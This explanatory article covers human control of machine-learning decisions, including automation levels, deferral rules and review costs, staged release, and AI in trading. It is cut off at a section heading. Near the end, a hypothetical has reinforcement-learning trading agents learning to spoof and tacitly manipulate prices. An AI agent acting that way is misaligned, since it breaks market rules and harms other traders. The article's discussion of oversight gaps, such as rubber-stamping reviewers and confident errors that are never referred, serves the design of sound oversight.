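# Where humans retain control of consequential decisions in systems that use machine learning

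## At which steps between data and decision can a person hold control?

Machine learning software finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases. Banks use it to estimate whether a borrower will repay, hospitals to look for signs of disease in scans, and trading firms to forecast prices. In most of these settings, the model's output is only one stage in a longer process. People or software must first collect the data, and later turn the output into a choice and act on it. People may do any of this work themselves, approve what the software has done, watch it run, or stay out of it. How much control they keep depends on where they step in and what they can still change at that point.

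### A loan application, from form to payment

In an invented example, an applicant asks a bank for a loan of 6,000 euros through an online form. The bank's software adds her account history and a report from a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's debts. A model trained on earlier loans then estimates a 14% probability that she will fail to repay. The software compares this estimate with a threshold and drafts an offer if the estimate is lower or a refusal if it is higher. A loan officer may look at the file before the bank sends its reply. If the bank approves the loan, the software draws up the contract and sends the money.

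The decision point is the step in this sequence at which one course of action becomes fixed. Formally, it is the officer's signature, but it can come much earlier.

### Four functions and ten levels

The usual way to divide such a process comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a machine can take over. It can acquire information, which at the bank means the form, the account history and the bureau report. It can analyse that information, which produces the 14%. It can select a decision, here by comparing the score with the threshold. And it can carry out the decision by issuing the contract and the payment.

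Each function can run anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. The best-known scale of automation, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978, has ten levels. Its wording fits choosing and carrying out an action better than gathering data.

| Level | What the computer does | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The officer reads a paper file and decides |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The screen lists every loan the bank sells |
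| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen shows three suitable loans |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen proposes a refusal |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The money goes out once the officer clicks |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The money goes out in two hours unless the officer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The officer gets a notice of every payment |
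| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The officer can look payments up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | The officer hears of some payments |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the person | The officer plays no part |

One system can have different levels of automation for different functions. The bank might collect data and compute scores with no person involved, make the choice at level 5, and run the payment at level 7. A competitor's staff might interview every applicant and type in their own notes, then leave the decision to the software alone. A single grade for how automated each bank is would hide whether a person has a say in the decision, which is the difference that matters most to an applicant.

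### In the loop and on the loop

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) finds a break between levels 5 and 6 of this otherwise even scale. At level 5, no money goes out until the officer approves the loan, while at level 6 the money goes out unless she stops it. So if she is ill or has too many files, loans wait for her at level 5 but go out anyway at level 6.

These two arrangements are commonly called human in the loop, where nothing happens until a person approves or decides the case, and human on the loop, where the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. One person can have both roles with the same machine. In Baum and Laux's example, a car waits for the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes but picks its own route unless the driver overrides it.

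*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) contrasts loan decisions with one of the loop metaphor's earliest appearances, Sheridan's diagram of a remotely controlled machine, in which signals ran from the sensors to a controller and commands ran back to the motors. It argues that a loan decision is not a loop in this sense, because the data come from many places and the result does not routinely flow back to them. Its larger complaint is that firms and commentators say "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without disclosing what the person does, a practice it compares to greenwashing. This seems a fair criticism of sales language, but it does not affect the two definitions above, which depend only on what happens when the person does nothing.

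Human oversight is a wider term that means monitoring a system, judging its outputs and being able to intervene, whether or not a person decides each case. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes it as a deliberate activity that an organisation explicitly assigns to someone. Baum and Laux add that the overseer needs preparation and a real capacity to reduce risk. By that standard, an officer who approves every file without reading it is in the loop but is not exercising oversight.

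### Control over one case and control over the system

Approving, vetoing and overriding each affect a single case. A person overrides the model by deciding against its output, as when the officer lends to the applicant despite the 14%. Other people at the bank control every case at once through the system itself. They choose the data and the objective (what the model learns to predict), set the threshold, impose limits such as a maximum sum for automatic loans, and decide when to launch the system and when to shut it down.

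The threshold shows how much this second kind of control can affect decisions. Suppose the bank earns 600 euros on a loan that is repaid and loses 5,400 euros on one that defaults. If *p* is the probability of default, lending is profitable on average when 600 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 5,400 × *p*, which holds for any *p* below 10%. The applicant, at 14%, is refused. Now suppose a manager learns that the bank recovers more from defaulters than it used to, and lowers the expected loss on a default to 2,400 euros. The threshold rises to 20% and the applicant gets her loan, although nothing about her has changed and no officer has looked at her file again. (The calculation assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that about 14 in 100 of the applicants it puts at 14% do default.) Banks have another control of this kind in choosing which scores go to an officer, and there are several rules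 they can use.

Baum and Laux sort corrective control by its timing. A person can watch the system and step in while it runs. She can review its record every day or week, as the reviewers in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* did. This comes too late for cases already decided but can change how the system treats later ones. Or she can set limits before the system acts. In Baum and Laux's example, a car brakes in an emergency too fast for any driver to correct it, but someone can adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux count such advance settings as corrective control, rather than ordinary design, only if a person can inspect how the system behaves in use and revise them.

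Early choices can settle a case before a person formally decides it. If the software rejects incomplete forms, an application from someone who is paid in cash and has no payslips may never reach the officer. If it does, she may also be given a score, a drafted refusal and a target of four minutes per case. She is free to disagree, but she has little time or basis for doing so.

Something close to this happened with SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA calculated the probability that people would repay and passed the scores to banks, which made the formal lending decisions. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports that the banks relied on the scores so heavily that they were in effect applying SCHUFA's result. In practice, the decision point had moved from the banks to SCHUFA, which made no loans. The Court of Justice of the European Union held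 in December 2023 that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision, though that is a legal question with its own tests.

A system can also influence decisions by changing what a person has learned to notice. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who has worked for a long time with an early-warning system in intensive care. Its predictions have reshaped her idea of a dangerous course of illness. She can still override the system's priorities, but her judgment has become less of an independent check, and nothing in the formal division of work would show this.

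### Following the model and rejecting it

Whether a person has real control over a case depends partly on her reliance on the model, which means acting on its output. Reliance can differ from stated trust, so an officer may say in a survey that she distrusts the score and then follow it in 19 files out of 20. Over-reliance is following a model when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, called over-reliance "misuse" and linked it to monitoring failures and biased decisions.

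Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, or to miss what the system did not flag. For example, an officer might pass a forged application because its score was good. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid a model in favor of a person or adviser who performs no better. For example, a branch manager might drop the model after one bad loan and send every file to a colleague whose record is worse.

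Both are hard to establish in real lending because doing so requires knowing who was right, and a bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

### Does more automation mean less control?

The ten levels put human control at one end of a line and automation at the other, so more automation appears to mean less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this mistake has misled designers for decades and that the car industry's six levels of self-driving repeat it. He proposes separate axes for the degree of automation and the degree of human control. Playing the piano is high on control and low on automation. An airbag is the opposite, since nobody has time to intervene. A surgical robot can be high on both, because it lets the surgeon make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach places. Shneiderman gives the Boeing 737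 MAX as an example of excessive automation. Its automatic flight-control system depended on a single sensor, the manual did not mention the system, and airline pilots had no training in switching to manual override.

The bank could fetch and check payslips automatically, and also let the officer correct a wrong income figure, rerun the score and see what would happen with a smaller loan. Compared with working on paper, this would increase both automation and the officer's power to reach the outcome she thinks right. Shneiderman's point holds if control means that power. If control means the share of the work a person does herself, then automation reduces it by definition, and the old trade-off is not very interesting.

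Defenders of the levels reply that they were useful for something else, predicting how people perform. *Designing automation for human use*, a review that went online in 2010, lists four effects by which designers should judge a given level: mental workload, situation awareness (knowing what is going on), complacency and loss of skill. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens et al., 2013) pooled 18 experiments to test the idea. It ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes over later functions or operates at a higher level within one function. According to Johnson (2025), the results showed that higher degrees of automation can improve routine performance and reduce workload, but they weaken awareness and make people worse at recovering when the automation fails. The experiments did not measure loss of skill, so the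 defenders' claim about that effect rests on other evidence.

Researchers dispute how far the result carries over to real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning, after twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, report that models of this kind were of little use there for predicting performance. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, answers that simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model can meet some of the doubts about its use in design. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, found that earlier driving studies had conflicting results on whether partial automation changes a driver's workload at all. The levels seem to be a fair guide to average tendencies in controlled experiments but a weak guide to any particular complex system. An average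 trade-off also allows for individual designs that escape it, which is all Shneiderman's argument requires.

### How far a person's answer can change the result

Levels and loops both describe who acts, whereas Chiodo and colleagues ask how much the person's input can alter the outcome. To make the question exact, they use the oracle machine from the theory of computation, a theoretical computer that can pause, query an outside source (the oracle) and continue with the answer. In their model the software is the machine and the person is the oracle. They do not assume that the person is correct or even consistent.

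The central notion is the "real query". A question to the person counts as real if the computation can branch at that point and the branches do not all lead to the same set of possible outputs. The power to halt everything does not count as an output. This gives three arrangements:

- In trivial monitoring the software puts no real queries. The person can let the process finish or stop it, and has no other effect on the result.
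- In endpoint action there is exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the output.
- In involved interaction there is more than one real query, and nobody can say beforehand how many there will be, because later questions depend on earlier answers.

Their illustration is a route planner. It can present one route for the driver to accept or reject, or offer several to choose from. The driver can also start by saying they want to visit a relative, then answer questions about dates, luggage and passengers until the software suggests a route, a train or another day. At the bank, an officer who can only release or block a drafted offer is doing trivial monitoring. If she chooses among three offers, that is endpoint action. If she and the software work through the applicant's income, the purpose of the loan and possible terms, with each answer shaping the next question, that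 is involved interaction.

Some arrangements fall between these types. If the software always asks a person the same 20 yes-or-no questions, the result is formally equivalent to one choice from a list of 2^20 (1,048,576) options. A person can manage 20 questions but not a list that long. Chiodo and colleagues concede that people do not work like abstract oracles, and so mathematics alone is not enough to choose the better design.

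They favour involved interaction because it lets the same person contribute to more kinds of problem, and each question exposes a step of a computation that would otherwise stay hidden. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not test it on people at work. They also acknowledge that long exchanges tire people and that it becomes harder to say afterwards whose input caused a mistake.

This taxonomy and Baum and Laux's can label the same arrangement differently. If a loan officer must sign every loan before it goes out, but can only sign or halt the process, Baum and Laux would place her in the loop because the money cannot move without her. Chiodo and colleagues would call her a trivial monitor because she cannot change what the offer contains. Both labels are correct, and a loan applicant would want to know both.

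A person who can stop a system also needs enough time to do so. Chiodo and colleagues class the test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018 as trivial monitoring. Uber was running the car in self-driving mode with an employee at the wheel. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds, and warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact. The employee, who had been looking down, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit. One could dispute the label, since a driver who takes the wheel in time does more than halt a computation, but here the warning came too late for the distinction to matter.

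The SCHUFA case shows the opposite problem, where people had the time and the authority but hardly used either. Chiodo and colleagues read it as a weak endpoint action that the court treated as trivial monitoring. A formal test identifies which answers could change a result, but finding out whether they do requires records of actual decisions. Even the formal test is difficult to check from outside, because an officer cannot tell from her screen whether the software uses her answer or records it and then ignores it. Only someone who can inspect the whole process could find out.

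## How does a system choose which cases go to a person?

A bank that scores loan applications by software seldom has enough officers to read every file, so someone has to write a rule for choosing which files they read. A system defers, or refers, a case when it hands the case to a person instead of deciding it. Systems do not automatically defer unusual cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists the belief that they do as a false assumption in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A system can register high uncertainty and decide anyway if nobody has built a way to pass the case on.

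### Five ways to pick cases

The simplest rule is to send every case to a person, who decides or approves it. The organisation then pays for staff to review every case, including those that almost anyone would get right.

Many high-volume systems use the model's score to choose which cases go to a person. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a model with two thresholds. It answers no below the lower threshold, yes above the upper one, and "pass" between them, which leaves the decision to a person. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a similar example from Facebook's content moderation, where an algorithm filters posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screen the rest.

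Under a value limit, every case above a certain sum goes to a person, whatever its score. AI agents are systems that use an AI model to carry out a sequence of actions towards a goal. For these, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a broader rule, in which an automatic policy handles low-risk, reversible actions and people review those that are irreversible, novel, high-impact or low-confidence.

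The German tax administration sorts tax returns by risk. A law in force since January 2017 allows fully automated assessment, but an official must check by hand any return that the risk management system flags, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*. Low-risk returns may go through with no official involved, which frees staff for unusual cases, according to Legal 500's *Germany Tax Disputes* (2025). The authorities keep the system's technical details secret.

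Under random sampling, people review a share of cases picked by chance, usually after the decision has taken effect. The EDPS points out that an error in a case nobody sampled can stay hidden.

The last rule leaves the choice to the person affected, who can appeal. It requires little work until somebody complains, but complaints mostly come from people the decision hurt, since a customer has a reason to write in when an insurer wrongly refuses a claim but not when it wrongly pays one. People also cannot contest an automated decision if they do not know they were subject to one.

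### When a review is worth its cost

Another invented case is an insurer that handles claims for lost luggage. Its model recommends paying or refusing each claim. Let *p* be the chance that this recommendation is wrong, *L* the loss from a wrong decision, *r* the cost of a review, and *h* the reviewer's error rate on claims of this kind.

If the software decides, the expected loss is *pL*. If a person decides, the insurer pays *r* for the review and can still expect to lose *hL* from the reviewer's own mistakes. Referral is the cheaper course when *pL* is greater than *r* + *hL*. Dividing by *L* gives the rule:

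refer when *p* > *h* + *r*/*L*

Suppose a review costs £20 and reviewers err on 5% of claims. If a mistake on a claim costs £1,000, a review is worthwhile when the system's chance of error is above 5% + 2% = 7%. If a mistake costs £100, the cut-off is 5% + 20% = 25%. If a mistake costs £20, the cut-off is 105%, so a review is never worthwhile.

The same inequality gives a value limit. A claim with a 10% chance of error is worth reviewing only if *L* is above *r*/(*p* − *h*), which here is £400. The inequality also gives the two thresholds for *q*, the model's estimate of the probability of fraud. Paying is wrong with probability *q* and refusing is wrong with probability 1 − *q*, so a 7% cut-off sends every claim with *q* between 7% and 93% to a person. The band is lopsided if the two mistakes cost different amounts. With a loss of £1,000 for paying a fraudster and £200 for refusing an honest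 customer, it runs from about 3% to about 71%.

The formula is a simple case of results from research on deferral. Mozannar and Sontag prove that when reviews are free, the best policy is to defer whenever the model's expected error is higher than the expert's. They also allow for a cost per query. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) writes the cost of deferring as a weight times the expert's error plus a fixed consultation cost, which has the same form as *hL* + *r*.

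The inequality depends mainly on *p* being calibrated, as in the bank's lending calculation, and on a mistake doing the same damage whoever makes it. If a wrong refusal does more damage when no person has looked at the claim, the two sides of the inequality need different values of *L*, and the cut-off falls. *h* must be the error rate on the claims that reach the reviewer, which are harder than average. An insurer that uses its staff's overall error rate instead will refer too many claims.

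### Reviewers who copy the model

A reviewer who repeats the model's recommendation has the model's error rate, so *h* = *p*. The condition becomes *p* > *p* + *r*/*L*, which is never true. If the model alone decided 1,000 claims with *p* = 20% and *L* = £1,000, its errors would cost the insurer £200,000. Independent reviewers would cut that to £50,000 but add £20,000 in review costs. Reviewers who copied the model would add the same £20,000 without reducing the cost of errors.

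Copying on most claims does nearly as much damage as copying on all of them. If reviewers copy on 95% of these claims and judge the rest independently, their error rate is 19.25%, and a £20 review prevents £7.50 of expected loss. Reviews cost more than they save once reviewers copy on more than about 87% of claims.

An agreement rate alone does not show how much reviewers copy the model. The EDPS reports that an external audit found Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. On the luggage claims above, a reviewer whose mistakes were independent of the model's would agree with it about 77% of the time, so 95% agreement would suggest copying. But if the model and the reviewers were each right in 97% or 98% of cases, 95% agreement would be expected even without copying.

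A better way to estimate *h* is to plant cases with known answers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes mixing synthetic failures and known-bad outputs into the approval requests and counting how many the reviewers catch under their normal workload. X-ray screening already does this with Threat Image Projection, which shows screeners fictional threat items at unpredictable times and immediately tells them whether they missed one.

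### Errors the model is sure of

A rule based on the model's score can refer a case to a person only when the score indicates uncertainty, so it misses wrong answers given with high confidence.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) measured how often two small Qwen language models were wrong when they appeared certain. Each model answered each medical exam question 20 times, and the share of matching answers served as its confidence. When all 20 matched, the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller 68%. Both models are tiny by 2026 standards, so these percentages are no guide to leading systems. But a rule that treated full agreement as certainty would have referred none of these answers to a person, although their error rates were three to five times the 7% cut-off for a £1,000 claim.

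Comparing two automated opinions is not a reliable way to choose which cases go to a person. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an AI agent investigated 60 suspected frauds and reached the right verdict in 39. The researchers then tried a rule that sent a case to a person if the agent chose to escalate it, or if the agent contradicted a separate classifier whose score was clearly high or clearly low. The rule selected two cases. The agent had been wrong in both, but it had also been wrong in 19 of the 58 cases that no person would have seen. The researchers had designed the rule after looking at the same 60 cases, which would normally make it look more effective than it is.

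Apart from sending every case to a person, random sampling is the only one of the five rules that can find confident errors regardless of the case's value or whether anyone complains. If 2% of the unreferred claims are wrong, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. The EDPS advises varying the sampling rate, with more checks where risk is high or confidence is low. This is a sensible way to catch harm, but people must still check some confident cases to learn how accurate those decisions are. A system can also use triggers unrelated to the score. For example, the EDPS suggests that welfare claims software should alert a person when income records conflict with the income someone declared.

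### From the reject option to learning to defer

Work on this problem began with machines that read characters. Such a machine can leave a smudged letter unclassified, which is called the reject option. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) still cites Chow's 1957 paper on character recognition and his 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections. Chow's approach assigns a penalty of *c* to every rejection and 1 to every wrong answer, and the machine answers only if its confidence is at least 1 − *c*. This is the insurer's formula with *c* = *r*/*L* and a reviewer who never makes a mistake (*h* = 0). For the £1,000 claim, the model would decide alone only when it was at least 98% sure.

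Chow's derivation assumed that the designer knows the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that in real problems they are usually unknown. It reports that Fumera and colleagues found that Chow's rule performed poorly when the estimated probabilities were far from the true values, and that they proposed a separate threshold for each class.

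Madras and colleagues objected to giving every rejected case the same penalty, because the person who decides those cases is better at some than at others. In their example, a model is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment. A reject option would pass these patients to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting this type of melanoma, the model should still decide. Their alternative, which they called learning to defer, trains the model on its own error for the cases it decides and on the person's error for the cases it passes on. They proved that learning to defer reduces to the reject option when the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

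Researchers tested the method with simulated decision-makers, one highly accurate, one strongly biased against a group and one inconsistent across groups. Models that could defer cases to them made the combined system more accurate, fairer or both. No real judges or doctors took part, so the experiments show only that the method adapts to flaws the researchers built in.

Mozannar and Sontag's method adds "defer" to the model's list of possible answers. Training always strengthens the correct answer, and also strengthens "defer" on examples the expert got right. In use, a case goes to the person if "defer" scores highest. They proved that a sufficiently flexible model trained this way on enough data would settle on the best possible division of cases between the model and the person.

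They also showed why the model and the referral rule should be trained together. In their constructed example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and the model is too simple to fit both. If the model is trained alone, it does badly on both groups. Joint training lets it fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

The method needs a record of the reviewers' past decisions. If they made those decisions without the model but will now see its recommendations, the record may no longer reflect their error rate.

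### When there are too few reviewers

The insurer's formula assumes that a reviewer is always free. Suppose 1,200 of the day's £1,000 claims pass the 7% cut-off, but the staff can read only 400. The manager has to raise the cut-off until 400 remain, say to 15%. Reviewing a claim at the new cut-off costs £20 and saves £100 in expected errors. Claims just below it go unread, although reading them would save almost as much. The £80 difference is a fair measure of what another reviewer would be worth for each extra claim read.

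When claims are for different sums, raising the cut-off on *p*, the system's chance of error, picks the wrong claims for review. The manager should rank them by the expected saving from review, (*p* − *h*) × *L*, where *h* is the reviewer's chance of error and *L* is the sum at stake. If *h* is 5%, reviewing a £100 claim with a 40% chance of system error saves £35 on average, while reviewing a £2,000 claim with a 10% chance saves £100.

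A system can also slow down when its reviewers have too many cases. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a maximum load for each reviewer. Once the queue exceeds it, the system must add delay or pause its low-priority agents, unless the organisation brings in more staff. Companies have tended to prefer sending fewer cases to people. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft argued in a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

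Research has only recently begun to account for the shortage of reviewers. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most work on deferral pairs one model with one human and learns the deferral rule in advance from stored data. Newer papers add workload limits, though most still learn the rule in advance. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces the number of expert answers that training requires. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows both the available experts and their accuracy to change over time. In its hardest setting, their accuracy varies between perfect and random.

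*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accounts for reviewers getting tired. It decides who gets the next case based on the case itself and how many cases the person has already handled in the session. In effect, *h* rises as the session goes on. The study used simulated reviewers, whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines.

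Zhang and colleagues tested their method with simulated reviewers on a standard set of images in 100 categories. The reviewers' accuracy peaked at 80% to 100% and fell towards 40% to 50% as they tired, while the model alone scored 65%. The researchers measured accuracy across every split of the work, from all human to all machine, and averaged the results. Their method scored 74.0 and the best rival 71.0. On three other image sets, two of them medical or biological, the lead was between 0.9 and 1.5 points. It grew when reviewers tired quickly and mostly shrank when they stayed alert.

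The method still came out ahead when the simulated reviewers' fatigue followed a published curve, in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammogram readings. But only the shape of the curve came from real radiologists. In the simulation, each case tired the reviewers equally, and they recovered only between sessions.

Sending a question to an expert delays every question behind it, so the system designed by Saketos and colleagues refers a question only when the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the combined loss from the review and the added waiting. Their experiments assigned a loss of 1 to an error, 0.25 to a review and 0.03 to each step of waiting, and the expert had a 35% chance of clearing a question at each step. With an expert who is always right, the simple formula, which ignores waiting, would refer a question when the chance of a wrong answer,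 *p*, exceeds 25%. Their formula requires at least 31% even when nobody is waiting, and the threshold rises as the queue fills.

The system also has to learn how accurate the model is at each confidence level, but it gets feedback only on the questions it refers to a person. A rule that relies on early averages can overestimate accuracy at some level, stop referring those questions, and never collect the evidence that would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by assuming the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the reviews so far, so the system refers many questions at first and fewer as results come in.

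They ran it on 100,000 questions from sets covering school mathematics, harder mathematics and medicine, and measured the extra cost compared with a policy that knew the true accuracies from the start. A version of the method had the lowest extra cost in all six combinations of model and question set. On the mathematics questions, where the confidence score was informative, a rule that took the score at face value did about as well as the basic version. On the medical questions, that rule's extra cost was 20 to 65 times that of the best version. These results favour referral because they assume that the expert never errs, and the experiment did not allow for a person copying the model's answer.

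### Loosening review as a record builds up

Staged release applies the same caution to a whole system. People review everything at first, and the organisation reduces review as the system's record grows. An interviewee from the energy industry in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) supports keeping a human in the loop until confidence builds, after which firms can see how to "incrementally release the human". *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) recommends that clinical systems begin with monitoring and alerts only, and gain authority through evidence that includes the outcomes of real reviews. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Utah's pilot of AI-written acne prescriptions follows such a schedule, in which a physician checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they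 are issued, reviews those of the next 400 weekly after they are issued, and then spot-checks at least 10% each month.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) sets explicit conditions for how independently an AI agent may work, and applies them to each skill separately. The agent first only observes. It then produces drafts that a supervisor reviews in full, next produces work that a person must approve before it has any outside effect, and finally acts alone under monitoring. To move up after the drafting stage, its correction rate (the share of outputs that a person had to correct) must be below a fixed limit and lower than it was three review periods earlier. If a validated automatic measure of quality exists, enough outputs must also pass it, and in every case a person must authorise the step. The system demotes a skill without human approval when corrections become too frequent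 or the inputs look too unfamiliar.

Taken literally, the rule would hold back a skill with a perfect record, because a skill with no corrections in any period can never show a lower correction rate than before. Weber and Taneja acknowledge a more serious weakness, which is that a low correction rate may mean that the reviewers have stopped checking. They recommend monitoring the reviewers' engagement and planting test cases. Their pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts in each part, used another model to judge the quality of the agent's text, and did not test whether the rule promotes the right skills.

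A short record without errors proves little. If reviewers find no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could still be about 3%, since at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no errors in 100 cases. If the reviewers miss half of the errors, the rate could be about 6%. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 cases without errors and reviewers who miss nothing. A short trial can therefore justify less review where errors do little harm, but it provides very little evidence about rare, disastrous errors.

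In some fields, a person must stay in the loop however well the system performs. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, an interviewee who works in defence surveillance described a national law that requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, which rules out moving the person from in the loop to on the loop.

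## Who decides what in an automated trading system?

A firm that trades electronically may revise its prices many times a second, so nobody can approve each change. Its staff keep control mainly by deciding in advance what the software may do and by monitoring it while it runs.

In February 2026, the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets, published *AI in Trading*, which describes who decides what in automated trading. The report draws on discussions with FMSB's members, who have an interest in finding their present controls adequate, and it mostly reaches that conclusion. Its examples are still useful because they show which part of a trading system does what.

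### From the news feed to the price

The first example is a dealer in spot foreign exchange, the market for buying and selling currencies for near-immediate delivery. The dealer continuously offers a price at which it will buy a currency and a slightly higher price at which it will sell. Its software works in four steps.

An automated trading system starts by collecting market prices, the dealer's holdings, and text such as news stories, central bank publications and analysts' reports. Large language models turn the text into signals, such as a score for how gloomy the news is about the euro. These models are too slow to deal with clients directly, so the dealer uses them only to produce signals.

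Forecasting and risk models then process the signals. Some predict prices or client demand. Others compare the dealer's holdings with the amount of risk it is willing to bear, or estimate what a trade would cost, including its effect on the price. All of them update on live data.

In the third step, algorithms set prices for clients and decide how, where and when to trade. Some use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score.

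Automatic checks compare each trade with limits on price, size and total holdings before it reaches the market. These checks run independently of the AI models.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the dealer quotes 1.0999 and 1.1001 dollars per euro and already holds €40 million, close to its limit of €50 million. A central bank publishes a statement, and the news signal for the euro turns negative. The price model forecasts a small fall, and the risk model flags the holding as large. The pricing algorithm lowers both quotes by 0.0002, which encourages clients to buy euros from the dealer and discourages them from selling. A client buys €5 million. The dealer receives $1,000 less than it would have at the old price, and its holding falls to €35 million.

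No person took part in that trade, and software performed all four of the functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished. But people had set the €50 million limit and decided that the firm should deal in euros.

### Forecasts, routes and quotes

How much a model decides depends on its place in this chain. According to the FMSB, firms most often use AI for inputs such as price and volume forecasts, and use conventional code to act on them.

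One kind of automated trading system is an execution algorithm that aims for the volume-weighted average price, which is the average price of the day's trades weighted by size. Suppose a fund manager wants to buy 100,000 shares by the close. A machine learning model forecasts that 12% of the day's trading will take place in the first half hour, so the algorithm buys 12,000 shares in that time. If the actual figure is 8%, the fund has bought too fast and has probably paid a little more than it should have. It will still end the day with 100,000 shares, because a person set that number and the code keeps to it.

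A smart order router has more to decide, since it chooses the trading venue for each order and may split a large order into pieces. Each choice is fairly simple, but the router makes many of them very quickly. A model that sets quotes, like the one in the currency dealer's third step, commits the firm's own money at a price that no person has seen.

The FMSB argues that risk comes from the scope and complexity of the task, not from the AI technique. This is sensible up to a point, since the same neural network can do less damage forecasting volumes than setting prices. But a model can determine every trade without placing orders itself. If the code buys 1,000 shares whenever the model forecasts a rise of more than 0.1%, all the judgment is in the forecast. The banks that followed SCHUFA's credit scores relied on a model's output in a similar way.

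In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, describes firms that produce trading signals with deep learning, reinforcement learning or generative AI. The firms pass these signals to conventional algorithms, which often trade on them without human intervention. ESMA is concerned about this arrangement and wants firms to take the risks of such signals into account when they set their trading limits. The FMSB wrote in the same month that it understood no firm was using generative AI directly in trading. Both accounts can be true, because a firm can use a language model only to score the news and leave the trading to a conventional algorithm.

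Some tools can either advise a person or bypass them. In another of the FMSB's examples, a client asks a firm for a price, and an AI system searches the firm's emails, call records and past trades with that client. It recommends a less favourable price because the client has traded much less in the past two months and has missed agreed targets. In some cases a sales trader sees this recommendation as a short prompt and can ignore it, while in others it goes straight to the pricing engine. The firm may be unable to explain to the client why the price changed, and a trader who sees the prompt may come to follow it without thinking.

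### Market makers that learn

In the FMSB's riskiest scenario, two large market makers each use a reinforcement learning agent to trade the bonds of medium-sized companies. Market makers continuously offer to buy and to sell, and earn the difference between the two prices. The agents adjust prices, order sizes and that difference with little human input, and they keep learning from their own results.

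Two trading agents may react to the same event by pulling back from the market, which would leave sellers without buyers and cause sharp price swings. An agent's own purchases may also raise the price, and the agent may treat the rise as a reason to buy more. An agent could also learn, without anyone intending it, to place large orders on the other side of the market and quickly cancel them because this helps its real orders go through. Regulators call this spoofing and prohibit it.

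Limits on single orders would do little against spoofing, because the offence lies in the pattern of placing and cancelling orders, each of which can be of normal size and price. The FMSB therefore calls for separate controls that look for prohibited patterns, and for two named people to be responsible for every agent, one who owns the code and one who answers for its use and risks. It also concedes that the agents' autonomy would make it harder, under existing rules, to test a system and to show that its controls are reasonable.

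The FMSB is less worried about collusion, which it considers no different in principle from collusion between two human traders or two firms with automated strategies. However, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that trading programs in a simulation from the Wharton business school never communicated, yet could gradually end up manipulating prices by responding to one another's moves. The simulation does not establish that this happens in real markets, but it weakens the comparison with human traders, because they often leave calls and messages for investigators to find, while the programs would leave only their orders.

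The scenario is hypothetical. The FMSB reports that no AI model in wholesale trading currently operates with full autonomy.

### What people settle before trading starts

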